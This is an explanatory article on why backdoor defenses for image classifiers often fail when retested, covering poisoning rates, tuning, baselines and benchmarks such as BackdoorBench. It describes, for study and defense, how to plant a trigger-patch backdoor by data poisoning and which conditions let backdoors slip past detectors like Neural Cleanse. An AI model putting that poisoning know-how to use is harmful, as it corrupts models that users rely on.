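# Hyperparameter sensitivity and reproducibility failures in backdoor defense papers

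## What a backdoor defense paper measures, and the choices it makes

A backdoor in a machine learning model is hidden behavior that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. On all other inputs the model works as its user expects, so ordinary testing does not expose the backdoor. Attackers can plant one by tampering with training data, taking control of the training, or editing the weights of a finished model. A backdoor defense is a method for finding or removing the hidden behavior. Researchers have published hundreds of defenses since 2018. Many had near-complete success in their authors' own tests but did much worse when other people retested them.

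In *Fine-Pruning*, an early defense paper, Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) reduced the success rate of an attack on a face recognition model from 100% to 0%, and that of an attack on a speech recognition model from 77% to 2%. In *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, Li, Koren and colleagues (2021) tested the same method against ten attacks on a dataset of small photographs, and the attacks still worked on an average of 75% of the triggered images. Both results can be correct because the two groups attacked different models with different triggers, and a defense's success rate depends on such details.

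### Planting a backdoor and measuring it

The usual first test for a defense is a patch attack from *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017). One of the paper's backdoored models classified a stop sign as a speed-limit sign whenever the stop sign had a certain sticker on it.

The same attack is easy to set up on CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of 32×32-pixel color images in ten classes, with 50,000 training images (5,000 per class) and 10,000 test images. The attacker picks a target class, say "bird", and takes 500 training images of other things. The attacker paints a white four-by-four-pixel square in the bottom right corner of each image and changes its label to "bird". The poisoning rate, meaning the share of training examples that carry the trigger, is now 1%. When a model is trained normally on this data, it lowers its training error by learning the white square, because the square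 perfectly predicts the label in those 500 images and the trucks and horses in them do not. The model still learns to recognize real birds using the unaltered images.

Researchers test a defense on a backdoored model, called the victim model, and describe that model with two numbers. Clean accuracy is its accuracy on ordinary test images. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs for which it gives the output the attacker wants. To measure the ASR here, a tester could stamp the square on the 9,000 test images that are not birds and count how many the model classifies as birds. If it classifies 8,910 that way, the ASR is 99%. The attacker wants both numbers to be high, because users will reject a model with poor clean accuracy. The defender wants a low ASR with little change in clean accuracy.

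Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, report real figures for attacks of about this size. With 500 mislabeled images aimed at the class "bird", one of their models had an ASR of 89.8% and a clean accuracy of 92.3%, compared with 92.7% for a model trained on clean data. Their defense reduced the ASR to 1.5%.

Even a model with no backdoor can have an ASR above zero. For one trigger aimed at the class "cat", Tran and colleagues found that such a model put 8.0% of the stamped images in that class, so their defense fully succeeded when it left an ASR of 8.2%. The definition of ASR also changes with the attack. When the attacker wants any wrong answer at all, Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg compute the ASR as one minus the ratio of accuracy on triggered inputs to accuracy on clean ones, so 29% on that scale is not comparable to 29% for the birds.

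### Seven defenses

Fine-tuning is the simplest defense. The defender trains the victim model further, at a low learning rate, on a small set of trusted clean images to try to remove the backdoor. This often fails. *Fine-Pruning* explains that neurons that respond only to the trigger are inactive on clean images, so gradient descent does not change their weights.

In Fine-Pruning, the defender first runs clean images through the model, ranks the neurons of the last convolutional layer by average activation, and deletes them, starting with the least active, until clean accuracy has dropped by a set amount. The defender then fine-tunes the model to recover the lost accuracy.

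Neural Attention Distillation (NAD) also builds on fine-tuning. The defender fine-tunes a copy of the victim model on clean images and uses it as a teacher. The defender then trains the victim model on the same images to match both the correct labels and the teacher's attention maps, which show where in an image the inner layers respond most strongly.

Neural Cleanse (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) assumes that a backdoor makes one class reachable with an unusually small change to the input. For each class, the defender searches for the smallest patch that makes the model assign clean images to that class, by minimizing the classification error plus a penalty on the patch's size. A class that needs a far smaller patch than the others is probably the attacker's target. To judge whether a patch is far smaller, the defender computes an anomaly index, which is the absolute difference between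 the patch's size and the median size, divided by 1.4826 times the median absolute deviation (the median of all such differences). Neural Cleanse flags a class when its patch is smaller than the median and its index exceeds 2.

Spectral Signatures, a defense by Tran and colleagues, cleans the training data. The defender trains a model once, collects its internal representation of every training image, and finds for each class the direction in which these representations vary most. The defender then deletes the images that lie farthest from the class average along that direction, which are suspected of being poisoned, and trains again from scratch. The defender has to supply an upper bound on the number of poisoned images, and deletes one and a half times that many.

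Anti-Backdoor Learning (ABL), by Li and colleagues, trains a clean model directly on poisoned data. It relies on their finding that models learn a trigger faster than they learn real classes. During the first 20 of 100 passes through the data, training pushes an example's loss back up whenever it falls below 0.5. Poisoned examples still fall below that level, and ABL flags the 1% of examples with the lowest loss as suspects. For the other 80 passes, the model learns from the remaining examples and unlearns the suspects by gradient ascent on their loss.

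STRIP checks inputs while the model is in use. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019) superimpose various other images on an incoming one and look at the model's predictions for the mixtures. If the incoming image contains a trigger, the predictions tend to stay on the target class instead of scattering as they do for a normal input, so STRIP treats low entropy (little variety among the predictions) as a warning sign.

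### One imaginary paper

Suppose a team has invented an improved kind of fine-tuning. Their abstract reports that the method cuts the ASR from 99.8% to 1.4% and lowers clean accuracy by half a point. Even if the team is honest and the code has no bugs, they had to make at least eight choices to get those results.

A backdoor defense paper has to choose which attacks to test, and that choice affects the average attack success rate (ASR) it reports. In their CIFAR-10 tests, Li and colleagues report an average ASR of 7.7% for Anti-Backdoor Learning (ABL) over ten attacks. The average is 21.5% for the three attacks on which ABL did worst and 1.8% for the other seven. A paper can leave out attacks without intending to change the average. Li and colleagues dropped some attacks on their other two datasets because they could not get them to work from the original papers.

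Another choice is the poisoning rate, and several defenses surprisingly do worse when it is lower. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024), who maintain the shared test suite BackdoorBench, ran ABL against a clean-label attack, in which the attacker stamps images that already belong to the target class and leaves their labels alone. Of the 500 training images that ABL isolated, all were poisoned at a poisoning rate of 10% and none at 5%, which left the unlearning stage with nothing useful to unlearn. This may be partly because 10% of CIFAR-10 is as many images as a whole class contains. Some researchers set the rate by its result, as Wang and colleagues did when they varied it between 10% and 20% until the attack succeeded more than 95% of the time. Definitions of the rate also differ. The "5%" reported by Tran and colleagues is 5% of one class, or about 0.5% of the training set.

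The team also had to train its victim models, and the training recipe (optimizer, learning rate, number of passes, augmentation and so on) seldom gets much attention. Gu and colleagues allow the attacker to change the learning rate and batch size, so in principle a defense should cope with any recipe. In practice, the recipe can determine whether a defense's basic assumption holds. ABL works only if the model learns poisoned examples faster than clean ones. Wu and colleagues saw the reverse with the small patch used in BadNets. The loss fell more slowly on poisoned images than on clean ones, probably because random augmentation during training disturbs such a small patch. Li and colleagues had trained their victim models without augmentation, reasoning that it hinders the backdoor, but used it when they trained with a defense. On CIFAR-10, the models trained with ABL were on average slightly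 more accurate than the undefended ones (84.8% against 83.6%). Augmentation seems a more likely cause than the defense.

Papers also choose how much clean data the defender gets. Wu and colleagues give fine-tuning methods 5% of the training set, which is 2,500 images on CIFAR-10. A smaller set makes it harder to maintain clean accuracy. The model's accuracy on those images also matters, because fine-tuning changes a model only as far as it still makes errors on them. In one comparison, the victim model already classified 99% of the clean images correctly, and fine-tuning barely altered its neurons' activity. Another victim model, with a higher poisoning rate, classified 92% correctly, and the same procedure weakened its backdoor considerably. Fine-tuning on images the victim model has never seen should therefore have a larger effect than reusing training images.

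The user of a defense must also choose the method's own settings. In ABL, isolating more than 1% of the data lowers the ASR further but also harms clean accuracy, because more clean examples are isolated. NAD has a weight that controls how closely the victim model must follow its teacher. Wu and colleagues found that a high weight badly damaged clean accuracy, while a low one left an attack with a blended-image trigger intact. The 1.4% in the example comes from the setting the team kept, presumably after trying several.

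Many defenses also need a threshold. In the three models that Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg pruned, the attack abruptly stopped working once between 68% and 82% of the neurons in the pruned layer had been removed. They stopped pruning when clean accuracy had fallen by more than 4%, which was late enough in all three cases. A more cautious rule could have stopped just before the attack failed and left the backdoor almost intact, and they note that a defender who does not know the backdoor cannot know where that point is. A detection threshold can look reliable because the tested models happen to score far apart. All six backdoored models of Wang and colleagues had an anomaly index above 3 and all six clean ones were below 2, so any cutoff between 2 and 3 would have separated them. This is good evidence that the index measures something, but it only weakly supports using 2 as the cutoff for a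 seventh model. The same cutoff wrongly flagged 23 individual classes in one face recognition model.

The team also had to choose baselines to compare the 1.4% with. On CIFAR-10, ABL's average was 67 points better than Fine-Pruning's and 13 points better than NAD's. If the team had compared ABL only with Fine-Pruning, the older method, the improvement would have looked about five times as large as it does against NAD.

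Finally, the team decided how many times to run each experiment. Suppose five runs end with an ASR of 1%, 1%, 2%, 1% and 60%. The best is 1%, the median is 1% and the mean is 13%, and a team that runs the experiment once will most likely miss the 60% result. Wu and colleagues point out that attack strength often varies considerably between repeats, even before a defense is applied, because the attacker usually picks the images to poison at random. Authors must also decide which victim models to count. Tran and colleagues repeated their experiments and report results for the runs in which the backdoor had taken hold, which they defined as an ASR of roughly 90% or more. This is reasonable, since there is little sense in removing a backdoor that never took hold, but it excludes weak backdoors.

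With three defensible options for each of the eight choices there are 6,561 possible experiments. A paper reports a handful of them.

### Three kinds of failure

People tend to use the term "reproducibility problem" for three different situations in which a later test gives worse results than the original, and the remedies differ.

Sometimes nobody can repeat the original experiment because the code is missing or the description leaves out a setting that matters. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) surveyed 183 defense papers and found no public code for about a fifth of them. Wu and colleagues left some methods out of BackdoorBench because they had too many settings, or too much randomness in their results, to implement reliably. Abad and colleagues report that they reproduced the defenses they tested, but they chose only defenses with public code that ran, so their result doesn't show whether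 defenses without public code can be reproduced.

Other experiments can be repeated, but their results change from run to run. Abad and colleagues ran one attack ten times against each of several defenses, keeping the dataset, model and poisoning rate fixed. Clean accuracy was stable for most defenses, but the attack success rate (ASR) fluctuated strongly for more than half. A single published ASR for such a defense may be genuine and still be a poor predictor of the next run.

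A result can also be repeatable but fail to carry over to new conditions. Against the clean-label attack, for example, ABL finds the poison at a poisoning rate of 10% but misses it at 5%, so two people who test it at these different rates will get opposite results without either making a mistake. Reproduction means repeating the original experiment under the original conditions and getting the same result, while re-evaluation means testing a published defense under conditions that its paper did not report.

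Most of the evidence against backdoor defenses comes from re-evaluations, which show that results do not carry over to new conditions. Very little of it shows that an original number was wrong. A defense's developers can therefore reply that their method would have worked if the testers had adjusted its settings to the new conditions, which they could not say if a reproduction under the original conditions had failed. The reply has some merit. Abad and colleagues used the default settings from each defense's published code throughout, and found that the ASR after most defenses varied widely between datasets. They call using defaults the only fair and realistic way to compare defenses, but concede that it probably made several of them look worse than they are.

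## How few attacks, datasets and models most papers test

A result that holds only under the conditions of its own paper could still be useful if those conditions were broad. To measure how broad they are, Abad and colleagues reviewed the 181 backdoor defense papers published at nine leading conferences, four in security and five in AI, between 2018 and 2025. They added STRIP and Fine-Pruning, which were published elsewhere but rank second and third among the defenses that other papers use for comparison.

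### What 183 papers tested

Most of the papers used about three datasets, one to three families of network and one to five attacks. CIFAR-10 was the most common dataset, and ResNet, a family of convolutional networks, was the most common architecture. The most common attacks were BadNets and Blended, which lays a faint second image over the whole picture. Both date from 2017, and none of the five most used attacks is newer than 2021. Most of the attacks change the labels of the poisoned images and use a visible trigger. About 58% of the papers considered an adaptive attacker, who knows the defense and designs the attack around it.

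More than 73% of the papers used CIFAR-10 or MNIST, a set of small gray images of handwritten digits. About 20% used ImageNet-1K, which has more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. Abad and colleagues describe the 73% in their introduction as the share of defenses tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, but in their conclusion as the share tested only on those datasets. The first description is probably right, because the second seems inconsistent with their finding that most papers use three datasets.

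They also counted which measurements the papers reported. At the AI conferences, about 65% of papers reported the attack success rate (ASR), but only 48% reported clean accuracy. At the security conferences, 80% reported ASR and 39% reported clean accuracy. Part of the gap is harmless, since a method that only inspects a model doesn't change its accuracy. But a method that alters the model can lower the ASR by ruining the model, and readers can't tell whether this happened without the clean accuracy.

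### From handwritten digits to ImageNet

Abad and colleagues then ran some of the defenses that had public code. They used three datasets: MNIST, ImageNet-1K and CIFAR-100, which has images of the same size as CIFAR-10 but in 100 classes. They trained three convolutional networks (ResNet-18, VGG-19 and DenseNet-121) and a vision transformer, ViT-B/16, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. They tested five attacks: BadNets; Blended; WaNet, which slightly warps the image; AdvDoor, whose trigger is a pattern computed to mislead the network; and the clean-label attack Narcissus. The poisoning rate ranged from 0.5% to 20%, and some runs had no poison.

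They report over 3,000 experiments in total and count 2,798 successful ones, excluding timeouts and the runs of two detection methods. They give the number of defenses as 16 in the abstract but 15 in most of the text. Their list names 16, but two share a line, which may explain the count of 15.

Two of the five attacks barely worked on two of the three datasets, even with no defense. AdvDoor had an ASR below 6% on MNIST and below 0.1% on ImageNet-1K, and Narcissus stayed below 2% on both. Narcissus did poorly on ImageNet-1K because a clean-label attacker can stamp only images of the target class, which make up about 0.1% of the dataset. The results on MNIST and ImageNet-1K therefore depend on the other three attacks, BadNets, Blended and WaNet.

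On MNIST several defenses did well. Neural Attention Distillation (NAD) and PDB, which plants a harmless backdoor to suppress the attacker's, reduced the ASR to 10–18% and kept clean accuracy at 92–99%. On CIFAR-100 they were still among the best, but they lost more accuracy and removed less of the backdoor. On ImageNet-1K nearly every defense failed. The table gives averages over attacks and networks at a poisoning rate of 5%. The undefended networks, trained on clean data, averaged about 80% accuracy on CIFAR-100 and 69% on ImageNet-1K. Some runs failed, so each average covers a slightly different set of experiments, and small differences between averages mean little.

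| Defense | CIFAR-100: ASR | CIFAR-100: clean accuracy | ImageNet-1K: ASR | ImageNet-1K: clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAD | 20.5% | 61.8% | 50.0% | 0.1% |
| PDB | 22.0% | 62.2% | no result | no result |
| I-BAU | 25.9% | 38.6% | 4.4% | 1.7% |
| Trap and Replace | 17.9% | 53.3% | 11.0% | 14.4% |
| AIBD | 17.4% | 2.8% | no result | no result |
| Spectral Signatures | 79.6% | 55.0% | 97.7% | 15.5% |
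| BadExpert | 87.9% | 82.2% | 69.0% | 76.9% |
| Meta-Sift | 47.5% | 12.2% | 0.5% | 71.1% |

Reporting only the attack success rate (ASR) can make a defense look excellent even when it destroys the model's accuracy. I-BAU reconstructs triggers and fine-tunes a model to forget them. On ImageNet-1K, it cut the ASR to 4.4%, but the resulting model classified fewer than 2% of ordinary photographs correctly. AIBD had a similar result on CIFAR-100. BadExpert, which tries to filter out triggered inputs, preserved accuracy but left most of the attacks working.

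Fine-tuning probably destroyed the networks behind NAD's 50% ASR on ImageNet-1K and left about half of them stuck on the target class. Their clean accuracy was 0.1%, which is what a network gets on 1,000 classes if it gives the same answer for every image. Such a network has an ASR of 100% if that answer is the attacker's target and 0% otherwise. NAD also averaged an ASR of 50% in the runs without poison, where there was no backdoor to trigger.

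Meta-Sift was the exception on ImageNet-1K. It reduced the ASR to 0.5%, kept accuracy at the undefended level, and did well on all four architectures. Meta-Sift supplies other defenses with clean images and is not a complete defense itself. Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022), in *META-SIFT*, first measured how clean such images have to be. When they put 8 poisoned images into the 1,000 that I-BAU used, the ASR after the defense rose from 13% to 82%. In another defense, which detects poisoned images, a single poisoned image in the reference set of 100 cut the detection rate from 99.95% to 3%.

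Meta-Sift, a method by Zeng and colleagues, searches poisoned training data for a subset that is safe to use. It looks for a split where a model trained on one part does as badly as possible on the other. Poisoned images differ statistically from clean ones, so a model trained only on clean images should do badly on them. Finding the best split exactly would take too long, so Meta-Sift gives every image a weight and adjusts the weights by gradient descent. Zeng and colleagues tested it on four datasets under twelve attack settings and report that in a wide range of these settings, every image it selected was clean.

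That makes Meta-Sift's results on CIFAR-100 surprising. Clean accuracy was about 12%, and the ASR rose with the poisoning rate, from 8% at 0.5% poisoning to 68% at 20%. A researcher who tested Meta-Sift only on CIFAR-100 would reject it, even though its ImageNet-1K results alone would suggest that the problem is nearly solved.

Abad and colleagues do not explain the reversal, but one possible explanation is pretraining. Their ImageNet-1K networks probably started from published weights trained on clean ImageNet photographs, because their vision transformer reached 82% accuracy even though they stopped runs after 10 hours, or in some cases 24. Reaching that accuracy normally takes far more computation. If a pretrained network then sees only a small, clean selection of images, it will stay accurate and never learn the trigger. On CIFAR-100, the same procedure would require the network to learn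 100 new classes from very few examples. If this is right, the near-perfect score is due more to the starting weights than to Meta-Sift.

Abad and colleagues tested 16 of 183 defenses, all on images, and did not run CIFAR-10, the dataset behind most of the published claims, which limits what their experiments prove about the field. They used default settings, so NAD's accuracy of 0.1% looks more like a failed training run than a sound test of the method's central idea. The experiments do show that a defense run with its published settings often does not transfer to a larger dataset.

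### Changing the attack or the network

Results also depend on the model architecture. Trap and Replace tries to confine the backdoor to one part of the network and then replaces that part. On CIFAR-100, it reduced the ASR to about 7% in DenseNet-121, with 63% accuracy, but the ASR remained at about 51% in the vision transformer. Abad and colleagues attribute this to a design suited to convolutional networks, which most papers test. On MNIST, many defenses also reduced the vision transformer's accuracy, while the convolutional networks' accuracy stayed high.

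Which of two defenses looks better can depend on which attack a paper tests. *TrojanZoo* (2020), an earlier shared test suite, includes STRIP and Fine-Pruning, with ten backdoored models per attack. With its threshold set to wrongly flag 5% of clean inputs, STRIP caught 7% of the triggered inputs from BadNets, but 91% and 99% of those from Latent Backdoor and IMC, two stronger attacks that use optimization to tie the trigger more tightly to the model. Fine-Pruning showed the reverse pattern, cutting the ASR of BadNets by 83 points but that of the two stronger attacks by only 27 or 28, the smallest reductions among the eight attacks in the suite.

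The more strongly a trigger dominates the prediction, the more easily STRIP catches it. Fine-Pruning does poorly against these two attacks because they optimize over all the neurons, not just those that clean images leave inactive. So a defense that works against a sophisticated attack may still fail against a simple one. For example, Abad and colleagues found that a defense that clusters the training data left BadNets, the oldest attack in their study, with an attack success rate of 93.8% on CIFAR-100.

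### Neural Cleanse outside its original tests

Neural Cleanse has had more of these retests than most defenses. In its own paper, it correctly separated six backdoored models from six clean ones. The same year, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *TABOR*, trained 20 backdoored networks on GTSRB, a dataset of German traffic signs in 43 classes, and another 20 on part of ImageNet. They varied the trigger's shape (a square or the Firefox logo), size and corner of the image. Neural Cleanse often missed the backdoor, and it also reported one in a clean network. Guo and colleagues were presenting a rival method, so they had an interest in finding such cases, but any attacker could make the same variations.

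In *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures*, Qiu, Ma and colleagues (2022) tested Neural Cleanse and had no rival method to promote. They ran its inventors' published code and chose an easy trigger, a white square or triangle covering 3.5% of the image. They varied the network, training VGG-19, ResNet-101, Inception-v4 and ResNeXt-152 on both CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, with one clean and one backdoored copy for each pairing. Every backdoored copy had an ASR above 99%.

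Neural Cleanse correctly classified both the clean and backdoored copies in only one of the eight pairings, VGG-19 with CIFAR-10. In five pairings it classified both copies as clean. With VGG-19 and ResNet-101 on GTSRB, it flagged both copies as backdoored, so testing only the backdoored copies would have made these two pairings look like successes. In the deeper networks, the patches it reconstructed tended to resemble the target class instead of the trigger. Qiu and colleagues suggest that deeper networks form more abstract features, which makes the trigger harder to recover.

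Guo and colleagues had reached the opposite conclusion about depth. They too tested more complex networks, and Neural Cleanse found the backdoor in both. But their larger traffic-sign network had only ten convolutional layers, and their larger ImageNet network was the 50-layer ResNet-50. The three architectures on which Neural Cleanse failed on both datasets in 2022 have between 101 and 152 layers. Both findings can therefore be right, but each study used only one backdoored network per condition, and nobody knows how much retraining would change the outcome.

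Qiu and colleagues also found that Neural Cleanse passes every two-class network as clean, however obvious the backdoor. This can be shown without an experiment. Suppose the smallest patches that Neural Cleanse finds for the two classes have sizes *a* and *b*, with *a* smaller than *b*. The median of two numbers is their midpoint, so both sizes differ from it by (*b* − *a*)/2, and the median of these differences is also (*b* − *a*)/2. The anomaly index divides each size's difference from the median by 1.4826 times the median difference, so it always equals 1/1.4826, or about 0.67, and never exceeds the cutoff of 2. A single two-class task in the original tests would have exposed this failure.

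A defense can work on one small dataset and fail on another. Pandey and Ye (2025), in *Quantization Blindspots*, tested Neural Cleanse on compressed networks, since companies often compress models before deploying them. When they simulated storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 32, Neural Cleanse still detected a BadNets backdoor in a network trained on GTSRB but missed one in a network trained on CIFAR-10. The backdoors still worked, with an ASR above 90%. The images in both datasets are 32 pixels wide, so a researcher might easily have treated one dataset as a substitute for the other.

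### Why a narrow suite overstates a defense

Researchers usually build a defense around a pattern they have noticed in backdoored networks, such as poisoned examples having an unusually low loss or one class being unusually easy to reach. If they then test the defense on the same kind of network, with the same dataset and similar triggers, they mostly confirm that the pattern is present where they first saw it.

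Guo and colleagues proposed TABOR as an improvement on Neural Cleanse. They trained one clean and one backdoored traffic-sign network and looked at the patches that an optimizer found in each. The false alarms tended to be scattered, very large, or placed over the sign itself, so TABOR penalizes patches with these properties. The penalty for covering the sign makes sense only if attackers put their triggers elsewhere, and Guo and colleagues assumed that triggers sit in the corners. They tested only corner triggers, and TABOR did far better than Neural Cleanse in those tests.

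*TrojanZoo* independently compared the two methods against eight attacks. Their average anomaly indices differed by less than 0.3 for seven of the eight, and both methods scored above the cutoff of 2 on the same six attacks and below it on the other two. TABOR's advantage therefore did not extend to this independently assembled suite. The comparison is not evidence against TABOR's original numbers, though, because it didn't repeat the changes of size and corner with which TABOR had shown its advantage.

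Another detection method, ABS, is based on the assumption that one neuron or a small group of neurons carries the backdoor. It raises the activation of individual neurons and checks whether the network's output jumps toward one class. Qiu and colleagues ran the published code on VGG-16 and ResNet-18. ABS missed the backdoor when 11% of the training images were poisoned, even though the ASR was above 99%. It did better when half the images were poisoned. Qiu and colleagues suspect that such heavy poisoning concentrates the backdoor in a few neurons, while lighter poisoning spreads it across many. The ABS paper considers poisoning rates of 1%, 9% and 50% but gives a single detection score, which they could match only in the best case. They conclude that the assumption behind ABS rarely holds. In *TrojanZoo*, however, ABS gave the highest anomaly indices of five detection methods for most attacks.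 The assumption evidently holds in some test suites but not in others, and testing on a single suite can't show this.

Adding more tests of the same kind helps less than it seems to. Suppose a defense relies on a regularity that holds in half of all combinations of network, dataset and attack. If a team tests five unrelated combinations, the chance that the defense passes all five is one in 32. Now suppose the team tests five attacks on one network and one dataset, and the regularity depends mainly on the network and dataset. The five tests will mostly succeed or fail together, so the chance of passing all five is close to one in two. If the defense passes, the paper reports five good results in either case. Abad and colleagues similarly ask for diverse tests in preference to many.

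Selection before publication makes this worse. Teams normally try a new idea first on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet and BadNets, because the code is ready and training is quick. If the idea fails there, they drop it or change it until it works. Published defenses therefore tend to be the ones that do well in this setup, even if every team reports its results honestly. A narrow set of tests can also make a method look worse than it is, as CIFAR-100 perhaps does with Meta-Sift, but teams seldom write papers about methods that fail their first tests.

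### The case for small, shared datasets

Researchers have good reasons to stay with CIFAR-10. A shared dataset makes papers easier to compare, and a small one lets university groups with limited computing resources take part. Abad and colleagues agree that using the same dataset helps comparison, and their own study shows how much computing these experiments can require. The successful runs took more than 170 days of computing time. With preparation and failed attempts, the study used up the full annual computing allowance of two accounts on the Dutch national supercomputer. Some runs failed because they needed more than 300 gigabytes of memory, and three of the defenses, including PDB and AIBD, could not finish within 10 hours.

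This is a strong argument against requiring ImageNet-1K in every paper, but it does not justify testing only one architecture and two old attacks. Qiu and colleagues did all their work on one machine with an 8 GB graphics card. They found Neural Cleanse's failures on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB just by training other networks.

Researchers can also reduce the compute needed to test on large photographs by using only some of ImageNet's classes. Guo and colleagues took 50 classes with 400 images each, and the "ImageNet" in *TrojanZoo* has ten classes. These subsets keep the image size but have far fewer classes, which can also affect the results. In *TrojanZoo*, the ASR of BadNets fell from 72% on CIFAR-10 to 65% on CIFAR-100, which has images of the same size but ten times as many classes. Neural Cleanse searches for a patch once per class, so a ten-class test also hides most of the compute it would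 need on the full dataset. It therefore helps to check how many classes were used when a results table lists "ImageNet".

Comparability is a weaker reason for testing on the same few datasets than the computation that more tests would require. Two papers that both use CIFAR-10 may still differ in network, trigger and poisoning rate. Rates of 1% and 5% are the most common in the survey, but about 5% of the papers used 0.5% and about 10% used 20%. Even when everything matches, the results establish a ranking of defenses only for that dataset. In experiments by Abad and colleagues, NAD and PDB led on MNIST and were still near the top on CIFAR-100, but on ImageNet-1K one of them produced networks that could no longer recognize anything, and the other did not finish.

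## Which baselines a new defense is compared with

A baseline is an existing method that researchers compare with their new one to show that theirs is better. In their survey, Abad and colleagues found that most papers compare their defense with five or six others, while four papers compare it with none. The newest of the five most common baselines is Anti-Backdoor Learning (ABL), from 2021. A defense published in 2025 can therefore outperform all five without being compared with any defense from the previous three years. The ranking also depends on how well the researchers ran the older defenses.

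A baseline is inconsistent when researchers test the older method under different conditions from the new one. They may use different data or a different network, spend less time tuning it, or run a weaker version of its code. This can happen without bad faith, because researchers have often worked on their own defense for months and may have only a few days for each older one.

### Copied numbers, default settings and rewritten code

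The quickest way to get baseline results is to copy them from the original paper. The comparison is fair only if both papers used the same conditions, which they rarely do. *TrojanZoo* gives the example of two attacks, TrojanNN and Latent Backdoor, whose original papers used different datasets, networks and triggers. This made it hard to tell which attack was stronger from the published numbers.

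Copying a baseline's published results instead of rerunning it can change which method has the higher accuracy. In *Trap and Replace*, Wang, Hong and colleagues (2022) ran ABL on CIFAR-10 with its published settings and the network type used in the ABL paper. Averaged over ten attacks, ABL left an attack success rate (ASR) of 10.3% and a clean accuracy of 77.6%, compared with 4.8% and 82.9% for their new defense. Li and colleagues, who invented ABL, had reported 7.7% and 84.8%. If *Trap and Replace* had copied those numbers, ABL would have had the higher accuracy. The two sets of ten attacks overlap only partly, and the teams may have trained their networks differently, but the copied averages alone would not show this.

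Running the old method with its default settings avoids this problem but can create another, because researchers have usually tried many settings of their new defense and kept the best. Suppose two defenses are equally good, and each leaves an ASR anywhere between 0% and 40% depending on its settings, with every value equally likely. A single untuned attempt leaves 20% on average. The best of *n* attempts leaves 40%/(*n* + 1) on average, which is 2.5% for 15 attempts. A paper that tuned only the new method would therefore report an eightfold improvement even though the two defenses are equally good.

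Researchers also reimplement old methods in their own software, and the new version may be stronger or weaker than the original. The original Fine-Pruning tests allowed clean accuracy to fall by about 4%. *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2024) used a version from BackdoorBench that apparently allows a drop of 10%. That version can delete more neurons, so it is more likely to disable the backdoor. Fine-Pruning left an average ASR of about 75% in ABL's paper, but no later pruning method improved on it in the tests by Dunnett and colleagues. The looser limit may partly explain the difference, although the two studies also used different attacks and networks.

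### How Trap and Replace treated its rivals

Trap and Replace adds a second training task, reconstructing the input image, to confine the backdoor to a part of the network that can be replaced. The extra task makes most of the network learn ordinary visual features, so the backdoor ends up mainly in the last few layers. The defender then replaces those layers with new ones trained on a small set of clean images.

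Wang, Hong and colleagues compared a new defense with four recent ones, including I-BAU, whose inventors had tested it on a fairly small convolutional network. Wang, Hong and colleagues used a larger network, on which I-BAU's default settings gave unsatisfactory results. They therefore tried five learning rates for the trigger search and three for the network, and used the pair that worked best overall.

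They tuned the other methods less. For Adversarial Neuron Pruning (ANP), which deletes the neurons most sensitive to small changes in their weights, they tried five values of one setting, as its inventors recommend. They kept the published settings for ABL and Neural Attention Distillation (NAD) because the inventors of both had used the same types of network.

Wang, Hong and colleagues searched for better I-BAU settings, which made their own defense, Trap and Replace, look less impressive. I-BAU was the strongest of the four older defenses on both CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, the traffic-sign dataset. On GTSRB it left an average ASR of 5.9%, compared with 1.4% for Trap and Replace and 16.5% for NAD, the next best older defense. If they had left I-BAU out, or run it with settings that made it worse than NAD, their lead on GTSRB would have grown from 4.5 points to 15.1.

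The comparison on a 12-class subset of ImageNet leaves out I-BAU and ANP because their original papers gave settings only for CIFAR-10 and careful tuning produced no reasonable results. Omitting them and explaining why in the text is more honest than reporting a very poor score as a method's best. But the table for this dataset includes only two older defenses for comparison, NAD and ABL, and lacks the strongest rival from the other datasets.

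### TrojanZoo and BackdoorBench

A shared benchmark can remove many of these differences, because everyone runs the same code on the same victim models. The developers of *TrojanZoo*, released in 2020, described it as the first open-source platform for evaluating backdoor attacks and defenses. An early version contains 12 attacks, 15 defenses and common measurements. They criticized most papers for testing only a few attacks and defenses, on setups that did not match, and for assuming an attacker who does not respond to the defense. For example, nobody knew whether STRIP worked against a newer attack designed to make triggered and clean inputs look alike inside the network.

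Wu and colleagues released BackdoorBench in 2022, raising similar complaints but putting more emphasis on large-scale comparison. The first version had eight attacks and nine defenses. They ran every attack against every defense, and also with no defense, on four datasets and five networks at five poisoning rates, for a total of 8,000 results. By 2024 they had expanded the code to 20 attacks and 32 defenses and reported 11,492 attack-defense pairs.

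In each setting, 12 of the 20 attacks were tested against 16 of the 32 defenses, which covers 192 of the 640 possible combinations. Running all 192 on four datasets, four networks and five poisoning rates would give 15,360 results, and the 11,492 reported pairs are about three-quarters of that.

BackdoorBench also has a public leaderboard and downloadable poisoned datasets and backdoored models. Researchers can test a new defense on the same backdoored models used to test older defenses, which makes it much safer to copy the older defenses' reported results. However, the shared models reflect how they were trained, and a basic training recipe left some of them with low accuracy.

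Wu and colleagues also use a combined score, the defense effectiveness rate, which is

(1 + drop in ASR − drop in clean accuracy) / 2,

where an increase in either quantity counts as a drop of zero. A defense that does nothing scores 0.5, and a perfect one scores close to 1. The formula treats a point of ASR and a point of accuracy as equally valuable. A defense that lowers the ASR by 99 points and accuracy by 20 scores 0.895, slightly more than one that lowers the ASR by 75 points at no cost in accuracy (0.875). Many users would reject the first of these because of its accuracy, so the order of methods on such a score depends partly on a judgment about what matters.

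The choice of methods also affects the comparison. Wu and colleagues include only classic methods and recent ones from leading conferences and journals, and only if they are easy to implement and reproduce. This excluded methods with too many settings or unstable results, which typically have several steps that depend on outside algorithms or rules of thumb.

Leaving out defenses that are hard to implement is sensible for a shared codebase, since a poor reimplementation would itself be an inconsistent baseline. But it makes the field look more reproducible than it is, because the benchmark omits the methods most likely to fail a reproduction and its leaderboard doesn't show how many were left out. The effect on average performance is harder to guess, because the omitted defenses may be better or worse than the others. The experiments by Abad and colleagues have the same bias.

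### Sixteen mitigation methods and two old baselines

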